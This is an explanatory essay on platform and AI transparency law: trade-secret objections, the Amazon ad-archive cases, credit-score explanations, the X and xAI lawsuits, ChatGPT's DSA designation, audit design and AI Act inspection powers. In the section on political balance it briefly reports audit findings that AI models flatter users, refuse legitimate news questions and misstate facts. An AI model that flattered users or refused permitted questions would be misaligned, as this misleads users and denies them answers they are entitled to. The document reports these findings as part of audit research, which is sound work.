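Companies that resist disclosure usually make several arguments at once: rivals would copy the system, spammers would exploit it, users' data would leak, forced disclosure is compelled speech, and the public would learn little from source code anyway. Only the argument about copying concerns trade secrets in the strict sense, meaning information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret. A reason that justifies keeping information off a public website may not justify withholding it from an official who must keep it confidential.

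### The objections at their strongest

The fear of copying is most reasonable for information that takes a lot of work to discover but little to copy. Suppose an AI developer tests fifty collections of text and finds that five of them improve its model. A list of the five would let a competitor skip forty-five failed tests. The results of a feed's A/B tests would save a competitor work in the same way. China has restricted exports of personalised recommendation technology since 2020, so at least one government thinks it is worth protecting. A list of ranking weights alone is less useful to a competitor, who would still lack the users whose behaviour trains the models.

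Spammers want different information. If a service announces that it blocks accounts posting more than fifty links an hour, spammers will post forty-nine. The Knight First Amendment Institute named gaming as a risk when Twitter published its code in 2023, and people do read such releases to learn how to game the ranking. The helloai newsletter *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* offered to explain "what it means if you're trying to be seen on the platform". Ranking weights help a spammer less than an exact limit does, because the spammer still has to write posts that the model predicts will get replies or shares.

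Privacy is a separate problem because the interest belongs to users, and a company can't waive it for them. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people for researchers to study. It had replaced the names with numbers, but reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches.

The compelled speech objection is mainly American. A company that must explain in public what it considers hate speech has to take a position on a political question, and it may change its policy to avoid criticism.

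The argument that code reveals little is in tension with the fear that rivals will copy it, because a file that reveals nothing would be of little use to them. Both can be true if the file tells a rival's engineers more than it tells the public, but a company that argues both should have to show this for the particular file.

| Objection | Publication | Vetted researchers | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
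| Rivals would copy | Strong for test results, training data and trained models | Weak if they are independent of rivals | Weak if it keeps clients' secrets apart | Weak |
| Spammers would game | Strong for exact limits, weaker for ranking weights | Weak if they leave the limits out of their papers | Weak | Weak |
| Users' data would leak | Strong | Strong against giving them copies, weaker against a secure environment | Weak for small samples | Some force |
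| Compelled speech | Strong in the United States for opinions, weaker for facts | Weak for existing data | Weak for existing records | Weak, unless officials are retaliating |
| Code reveals little | Strong against publishing code alone | A reason to add data | A reason to add tests | A reason to add data and tests |

Regulators neither compete with platforms nor send spam, so companies have few good reasons to withhold records from them. Privacy is still a valid objection in some cases, because a government can misuse records of what its citizens read. Officials can also demand records to punish speech. In 2023 the attorney general of Texas, Ken Paxton, demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported on advertisements appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X. In May 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the demand, because it was probably retaliation.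 Media Matters is a critic of platforms, but a platform could make the same argument against an official who disliked its politics.

### Amazon's advertising archive

Amazon used the trade-secret objection to challenge full publication. Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires a very large service that shows advertisements to keep a searchable public archive of them, and to leave each entry up until a year after the advertisement last ran. Each entry shows the advertisement, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. After the European Commission designated Amazon's store as a very large service in April 2023, Amazon asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the designation and to suspend the archive requirement in the meantime.

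Amazon argued that a public ad archive would let a seller's competitors look up the length, reach and targeting of its campaigns and copy the most effective ones. Sellers might then, it said, move to smaller marketplaces that had no archive. It suggested opening the archive only to regulators and vetted researchers. In *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023), the General Court's president suspended the duty to publish the archive but still required Amazon to compile it. He reasoned that publication could not be undone, so Amazon would gain nothing from winning the case afterward.

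The president refused to suspend a separate duty to offer recommendations without profiling. Amazon had argued that nobody could quantify the harm, but it had also estimated that the duty would cost it between $500 million and $3.8 billion. The president replied that a company can later claim damages for a loss it can estimate. The loss from disclosing a secret is much harder to estimate, so companies that want to delay a rule have a good reason to object to disclosure instead of cost.

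The Court of Justice reversed the suspension six months later. In *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), its vice-president, Lars Bay Larsen, found that the General Court's president had relied on a long submission from Amazon about confidentiality without letting the Commission answer it. He then decided Amazon's request himself and accepted that publication would probably cause serious and irreparable harm, because nobody could later establish which competitors had read the archive and what they had gained.

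Amazon lost anyway, because Bay Larsen gave more weight to the public interest. Advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue, and the company had not claimed that the archive threatened its survival. A suspension could have delayed the law's benefits for years and freed Amazon from a duty that comparable platforms already had. He also thought a later victory would still help Amazon, because new campaigns constantly replace old ones and the company could then keep the new ones secret.

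The General Court dismissed the main case, *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), on 19 November 2025. The judges agreed that the Act's disclosure duties interfere with the confidentiality of business information, which EU law protects as part of the right to private life, but they found the interference proportionate. Amazon's own economic study had called information about an advertisement's success "crucial", but the judges pointed out that the archive contains no sales figures. They also noted that the advertisements are public, and that Amazon had not shown that competitors couldn't infer the targeting from the product and the platform.

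The judges dismissed the archive's commercial value a little too quickly. The archive shows how many people an advertisement reached, and if a seller keeps paying for a campaign month after month, it probably works.

The courts' answer to Amazon's proposed narrower archive is more convincing. Consumers can use a public archive to see which advertisements target other people, and journalists and consumer groups can search it for illegal products promoted to children. They couldn't do this if only officials and vetted researchers had access. A company that proposes a restricted alternative must therefore show that the people it would admit can do the work the law intends.

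Amazon also objected to giving data to researchers. In response, the General Court pointed to the amendment procedure and the confidentiality conditions for vetted researchers. The judges said that both of the Act's routes for researchers depend on a regulator's request, but only the route to non-public data does. The mistake matters little here, since a company can hardly claim secrecy for posts that anyone can read.

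The judgment does not settle whether a law could make a platform publish its ranking weights. The case concerned advertising records, and for most of the arguments the judges asked only whether the legislators' choice was manifestly inappropriate. The result may also change, because Amazon has appealed, as Tar reported in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (2026). The Commission appealed too, although it had won. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), the Commission argues that the judges should not have let Amazon attack some of these provisions in a case about its designation.

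### Explaining a secret credit score

The EU's data protection law gives individuals subject to certain automated decisions the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the courts call CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy and told her little about its method. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was good.

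On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that a company's explanation of an automated credit decision must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would do this for most people. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The judges suggested it could do so by showing how different data would have changed the result.

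Suppose a customer needs 60 points and scores 55. The company could tell her that moving house twice last year took ten points off her score, and that with one move she would have lost only five and passed. She can check whether the company is right about the two moves, and she learns only a small part of the formula. The company still has some reason to worry, because a competitor that collected thousands of these explanations could reconstruct a simple formula.

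A company that considers even this much secret must send the information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the two sides' rights and decides how much the person may see, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that a country may not fix the result in advance. An authority that has the real formula can also check whether the company's explanation is true. CK had no way to check, even though the explanation she received contradicted the decision.

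The right applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it does not cover most of what a feed does. But in July 2024 an Amsterdam court applied it to X, which had reduced the visibility of Danny Mekić's account, which he used for work. A journalist whose reach falls sharply after an automated restriction may therefore be able to demand an explanation. The people who posted the school notice in the earlier example almost certainly could not, because their post was only ranked below a quiz.

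### Moderation reports as compelled speech

X sued over AB 587, a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the state's attorney general twice a year. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, the reports had to cover how a company defined and addressed hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to include statistics on the posts the company had flagged in these categories.

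American courts are lenient toward laws that make a business state uncontroversial facts about what it sells. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided that the reports California required from social media companies went beyond such facts, because a company would have to give its opinion on contested political categories. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which the state needs a compelling reason and must restrict speech as little as possible, and concluded that the reporting rules would probably fail.

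According to Goldman (2024) in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, the judges suggested that California could instead ask a company whether it moderates certain categories, without making it define them. They also mentioned requiring a company to disclose a sample of the posts it had removed, without requiring its reasons. A sample might well tell the public more than a definition would, since people could judge the decisions themselves. But removed posts can contain personal information, so disclosing a sample meets the compelled speech objection but reduces privacy somewhat.

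California settled in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce the disputed reporting rules and to pay about $345,000 towards X's legal costs. The duty to publish terms of service remained in force. The ruling gives little guidance on confidential inspection, because California intended to publish the reports it received.

European courts are much more willing than American courts to uphold laws that compel speech. In the Amazon case, the General Court accepted that requiring Amazon to offer recommendations without profiling restricts its commercial expression. It upheld the requirement because Amazon could still personalise recommendations for users who don't opt out, and because European law gives legislators more latitude over commercial speech. The Eleventh Circuit had found a similar opt-out in Florida's law likely unconstitutional. Florida's rule covered social media feeds rather than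 product recommendations, but the two courts also started from quite different views of how far a legislature may interfere with speech.

### xAI and the training-data law

Another California law, AB 2013, has required AI developers since 1 January 2026 to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop any generative AI system available to Californians. The summary must address twelve topics, according to the ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

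Musk's xAI sued in late December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The Fifth matters most for trade secrets because it bars the government from taking private property without compensation.

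Older cases give the property claim some support. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data after promising confidentiality. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, because the state could publish the lists. A high-level summary of training data does not necessarily come as close to a recipe as those lists did, although a developer that had to name its five best sources would have a stronger case than one that could write "public web pages and licensed books".

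On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). California can enforce the law in the meantime, but Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* (2026) stresses that the judge did not declare it constitutional.

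xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In May it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute supported the law, arguing that developers control information about how their systems affect what people read. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by a group that campaigns for AI regulation, expected a ruling later in the year. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. Their cooperation suggests that developers can write these summaries without ruining their businesses, but perhaps only because a summary can be vague.

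### What X's published code reveals

X, formerly Twitter, has repeatedly published its code, which tests the argument that code tells the public little. The 2023 release showed that even incomplete code can expose a rule that an employee wrote by hand, in this case a boost for paying subscribers. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, cites the researcher Jonathan Stray's remark that if the boost counted as paid promotion, the Federal Trade Commission might require Twitter to label the boosted posts as advertisements.

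In January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code that recommends posts and advertisements, and to do so again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). That month's release showed how the system was built, but heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* found that it left out the weights, the ranking model's internal parameters and the training data. Readers could learn that a reply counts for a post and a block against it, but not by how much. In the quiz and school notice example, they would know that clicks and shares both help a post, but not which of the two posts ranks first.

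Researchers told Engadget, in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), that the release lacked the transparency they would need to understand how X works. Code may also be getting less informative. The 2023 system had hundreds of hand-designed features, while helloai describes the May 2026 version as one transformer, the kind of model behind chatbots, with a few processing steps around it. When a trained model replaces written rules, outsiders have less code to read, and more of the ranking depends on numbers the model has learned.

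The August 2026 release, which included the weights and a ranker that anyone can run, is much more useful. An outsider can give the ranker two posts and see which one it ranks higher. But the result depends on a user's history, so outsiders have to invent histories or persuade real users to donate theirs. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, commenting on an earlier release, calls it unsurprising that X withheld sensitive training data. X could hardly publish such data without exposing its users, so researchers would need to study it in a secure environment.

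X's willingness to publish its weights is also some evidence that rivals and spammers can't do much harm with them. It is weaker evidence for larger competitors such as TikTok, which may have more to lose by publishing theirs.

### Ways to disclose without publishing

Redaction is the easiest way to protect a secret in a document the public should see. Companies already redact their published audit reports, but someone has to check their reasons, or companies could remove whatever embarrasses them. Even a justified redaction can make a statement useless. For example, X's claim about how quickly it answered researchers is missing the number of days.

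Confidential rooms let outsiders examine material they may not take away. In American patent cases, experts often read source code on a computer without an internet connection and can print only a few pages. Copyright plaintiffs have examined OpenAI's training data under similar restrictions. In November 2024, *The New York Times* and other publishers told a court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the publishers' search results. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the folder structure and file names that made it useful. A regulator would do better to run the room itself, or at least to keep its own copy of the inspectors' work.

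Tiered disclosure gives each audience different material, as Simons and Ghosh proposed and the Digital Services Act partly requires. A service could disclose its current spam limit only to the auditor and the regulator, and publish old limits once it had replaced them. The public still has to trust the people with access. Amazon's proposal for a restricted archive was also tiered disclosure, but it failed because the public was one of the intended users.

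Review by an authority or a judge is the only one of these methods that tests each claim of secrecy before deciding who sees what. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires it when a company cites trade secrecy to withhold an explanation. The process is slow, though. The Austrian case, over a contract for €10 a month, reached the Court of Justice in 2022 and took about three years there. Judges may also need an expert to tell them whether a formula is unusual or just complicated. A company has little reason to withdraw a weak claim if the delay doesn't hurt it, so the authority needs a short deadline and the power to penalise unsupported claims.

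## ChatGPT under European law

On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI assistant subject to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* names it a very large online search engine and gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the added duties. EU legislators finished the Act a few weeks before ChatGPT launched in 2022, so regulators must now work out how rules written for feeds and lists of links apply to a service that writes its own answers.

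The designation is based on OpenAI's own count of ChatGPT search's average monthly users in the EU, which was 159.1 million. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) compares this with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing, the only other designated search engines. The earlier figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

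| Figure for the period to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

ChatGPT search was therefore well above the threshold of 45 million users by autumn 2025. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament in February 2026 that she aimed to finish the designation procedure by the end of March. The procedure took five months longer than she had planned.

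### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains that the Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and "returns results in any format". The phrase "in any format" matters most here because it covers a written paragraph as well as a page of links. The Commission's brief reasoning is that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web", so it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. It is a hybrid because it looks some things up and answers other questions from what the model learned in training.

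ChatGPT fits less well with another part of the definition, which requires a search engine to be an intermediary service. Such a service normally passes on or stores what other people have written. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the Tilburg law scholar Marco Bassini points out that ChatGPT produces most of its output itself. Joan Barata, a law professor in Porto, told Tech Policy Press in 2025 that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the Act's three types of intermediary. German regulators have since classified AI search answers as the companies' own content, which strengthens the objection.

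The fact that ChatGPT writes its own answers is a better objection to giving OpenAI an intermediary's immunity than to making it assess risks, because people still use ChatGPT to find out what is on the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the other available label, online platform, would have implied that the answers were other people's material and so offered OpenAI protection from liability. That protection depends on users having supplied the content, so the label alone would hardly have secured it, but OpenAI could have used the label in court.

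OpenAI has not disputed the search label. "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA", it said in a statement to PYMNTS, quoted in *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, adding that it was preparing to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI had classified the service this way in its transparency reports since 2024. However, the statement refers to "ChatGPT search", while the Commission designated "ChatGPT".

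### Does the risk assessment cover ordinary chat?

The Act should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if they then discuss whom to vote for and ChatGPT gets a candidate's record wrong. Stan takes this example from reporting by *Politico*.

Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", so the question is whether chat without web search is a related system. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that it is. They also mention a precedent against this reading, the Commission's designation of Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging. The comparison is imperfect because Snapchat's users write their own messages, whereas ChatGPT uses the same kind of model whether or not it searches, and a conversation can switch between the two without the user noticing.

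Excluding chat would also give OpenAI an incentive to make ChatGPT search less often, because this could reduce its duties, even though answers without current sources are harder for users to check. The Act also requires companies to consider users' mental well-being, which long personal conversations affect far more than searches do. Bassini expects that the Commission could require emergency measures for users in immediate danger, but these would achieve little if they applied only when ChatGPT was searching the web.

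The Commission has claimed the power to investigate "any related system", according to PYMNTS, but has not said whether that includes chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even if it does not, OpenAI has to examine how the model's training and its ranking of sources affect the answers that draw on the web. They also think the designation makes gatekeeper status under the Digital Markets Act more plausible, though the test for that status is more demanding.

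The law firm Slaughter and May expects AI companies to find it harder than older services do to assess risks before each major launch, because their models change so often. OpenAI would have to write assessments throughout the year if every new model counted as a major launch, but if none did, it could replace the model that generates ChatGPT's answers without first assessing the new one.

### What an auditor would have to measure

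OpenAI will also have to hire an outside firm for a yearly audit. If the timetable is the same as for the first designated services, the auditor will finish around January 2028 and the public will see the report by about April. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models that the auditor examined.

Outsiders can test some of what matters by asking questions, but only OpenAI has the records needed for the rest.

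| Subject | What outsiders can test | What only OpenAI's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | Which sites the answers name | Pages that ChatGPT retrieved but did not name |
| Accuracy | Whether the answers match the evidence | How often errors occur in real conversations |
| Political balance | Whether answers change with the user's stated views | Instructions and training examples on political topics |
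| Advertising | Whether advertisers appear more often in answers | How the system picks advertisements |
| Traffic to publishers | Visits that publishers receive | How often a link appeared without a click |

To see why the records matter, suppose an auditor asks 1,000 questions about local news that two newspapers have both covered:

| | Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT retrieves its article | 400 | 400 |
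| The answer names it | 300 | 100 |
| The answer names it and reports it correctly | 240 | 80 |

Outsiders can see only that A gets three times as many mentions. In the retrieval figures, which are invented, the search step treats the papers alike, so the difference arises when the model writes the answer. A may get more mentions because its articles are clearer. But OpenAI also pays some publishers for their material, so an auditor should check whether A is one of them. The error rate is 20% both in answers that name A and in answers that name B, so B's complaint would be about visibility, not accuracy.

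### The broadcasters' study of news answers

The largest test of assistants' news answers so far is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

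| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raises the total considerably; the other three average about 34%. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of all answers. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as fact and linked to a video from a different news organisation. A reader who trusted that answer might well have blamed Radio France.

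The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since their report also asks regulators to consider making public broadcasters' material easier to find in assistants. They began each question by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Few people do this, and it may have produced sourcing errors that ordinary users would not see. Neither point makes the accuracy ratings wrong, but an auditor would want raters with no such stake and questions in users' own words.

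The choice of questions matters even more. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. In a test with 80 questions as easy as the World Cup one and 20 as hard as the trade war one, the overall rate would be about 17%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 40%. A company that chose its own questions could cut its measured error rate by more than half without improving its answers. An auditor could avoid this by sampling real conversations, although someone would have to remove personal details first.

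The sample also has to be large. With ChatGPT's 678 rated answers, ordinary sampling error is about 3.6 percentage points either way. With 25 answers, the number EY usually checked in its platform audits, the error would be about 19 points. A true rate of 36% could then easily show up as 20% or 50%. In both cases, the uncertainty is somewhat greater if the answers come from a small set of questions.

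No full repeat of the study seems to have appeared in 2026. The EBU (2025) had hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the old results in July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Assistants change quickly, so the 2025 figures are poor evidence about the ones people use now. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% between the BBC's first study and this one.

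Smaller tests in 2026 had mixed results. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Every chatbot caught the falsehood in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots did better than the search engines overall, while the AI summaries above search results did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes research in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement.

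NPR's comparison with search engines is useful for auditors to copy, because people who stop using ChatGPT over a 10% error rate will look elsewhere, and what they find there may be worse.

### Political balance and advertising

An assistant's consistency is easier to test than its political balance, for which there is no agreed measure. An auditor can ask for the best case for a policy and the best case against it, then have people of different political views rate both without knowing which assistant wrote them. The auditor can also repeat a factual question while changing only the party the user claims to support. The toolkit accompanying the EBU and BBC study lists related faults, including flattering the user and refusing to answer legitimate news questions.

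Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots by giving them profiles of invented voters, each built to match one party's positions. In 56% of cases, the chatbots ranked one of two parties first, one on the far right and one on the left. Averaging these left and right recommendations might have made the chatbots look balanced, even though they gave many of the voters the wrong party. The Act may not cover this kind of conversation if ChatGPT answers without searching.

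According to Slaughter and May, OpenAI recently began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries, and says that it labels them, keeps them separate from the answers and does not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI will have to keep a public archive of these advertisements, like the one Amazon is contesting in court. The archive would show who advertised, but not whether the advertisements had influenced ChatGPT's answers.

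To test OpenAI's claim, an auditor could ask ChatGPT to recommend running shoes several thousand times, before and after a shoe company starts advertising, using some accounts that see advertisements and some that do not. If the share of answers naming the company rises from 20% to 30%, but only on accounts that see advertisements, that would be evidence against the claim. If the share rises on all accounts, it might only reflect new reviews of the shoes, or OpenAI might have changed the model for everyone. The auditor would need internal records to tell which.

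Bassini also asks whether the duty to offer recommendations without profiling applies to ChatGPT, which can adapt its answers to earlier conversations. If that makes it a recommender system, OpenAI may have to offer a version that ignores those conversations.

### Traffic to publishers and the AI Overviews request

Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Self-reports are only a rough guide to actual clicks. Publishers can count the visitors who arrive from ChatGPT, but not the people who read an answer based on an article and did not click through.

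Researchers have the same difficulty with Google's AI Overviews. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that Americans clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without one. The summaries may not have caused all of this difference, because Google tends to show them for longer, question-like searches, which may lead to fewer clicks anyway. An experiment that showed the summary to a random half of people making the same search would measure its effect on clicks. Google can run such experiments, and vetted researchers can request the results.

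Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is using its vetted access to find out whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. The Act names media pluralism among the systemic risks that a company must assess, so the subject clearly qualifies. The researchers would have to show both that news sites lose clicks and which publishers lose the most, because a large newspaper can survive a fall in traffic that would close a small one.

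Researchers will be able to make similar requests about ChatGPT from January 2027. The separate right to public data may help them less than it does on X, because ChatGPT has few public posts to collect and writes each answer when someone asks. A useful right of access to an assistant would have to include permission to send it thousands of questions automatically.

### Inspecting the model under the AI Act

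The Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT as a service, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers the underlying models, which are classified as general-purpose AI models. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* treats the two laws as separate layers of regulation. The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents a developer has to keep and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

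If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, which in this Act means large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, "including source code". A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

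As with X's feed, inspectors would probably learn more from a working version of the model than from its code. They could run the same 10,000 questions with and without its safeguards, and nobody could change the model during the test.

Article 78 requires officials and the experts they appoint to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. These rules answer most of the objection that rivals could copy the system. Theft is a more serious worry because a government copy of a leading model would attract spies. Inspectors could reduce that risk by working on the developer's own machines.

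The Commission can use these powers to enforce the AI Act's own duties, which concern documentation, copyright, training data and the most serious risks. It cannot use them to inspect a model simply because a publisher thinks ChatGPT ignores that publisher. There is some overlap, because the code of practice for developers of the most capable models includes harmful manipulation among the risks they must assess. Under a recital in the AI Act, a model built into a designated search engine is also presumed to meet the corresponding duties through the Digital Services Act, unless significant risks remain that the Digital Services Act does not cover. ChatGPT's designation may therefore reduce what OpenAI has to do under the AI Act, at least for the version of its model inside ChatGPT.

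The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, and appears to have left Articles 91 and 92 unchanged. The Commission's original proposal for these amendments would also have had its AI Office supervise AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines, which would have put the Commission in charge of both layers of ChatGPT's regulation.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. By early December it did not appear to have announced any use of Article 91 or 92, though it could have requested documents without telling the public.
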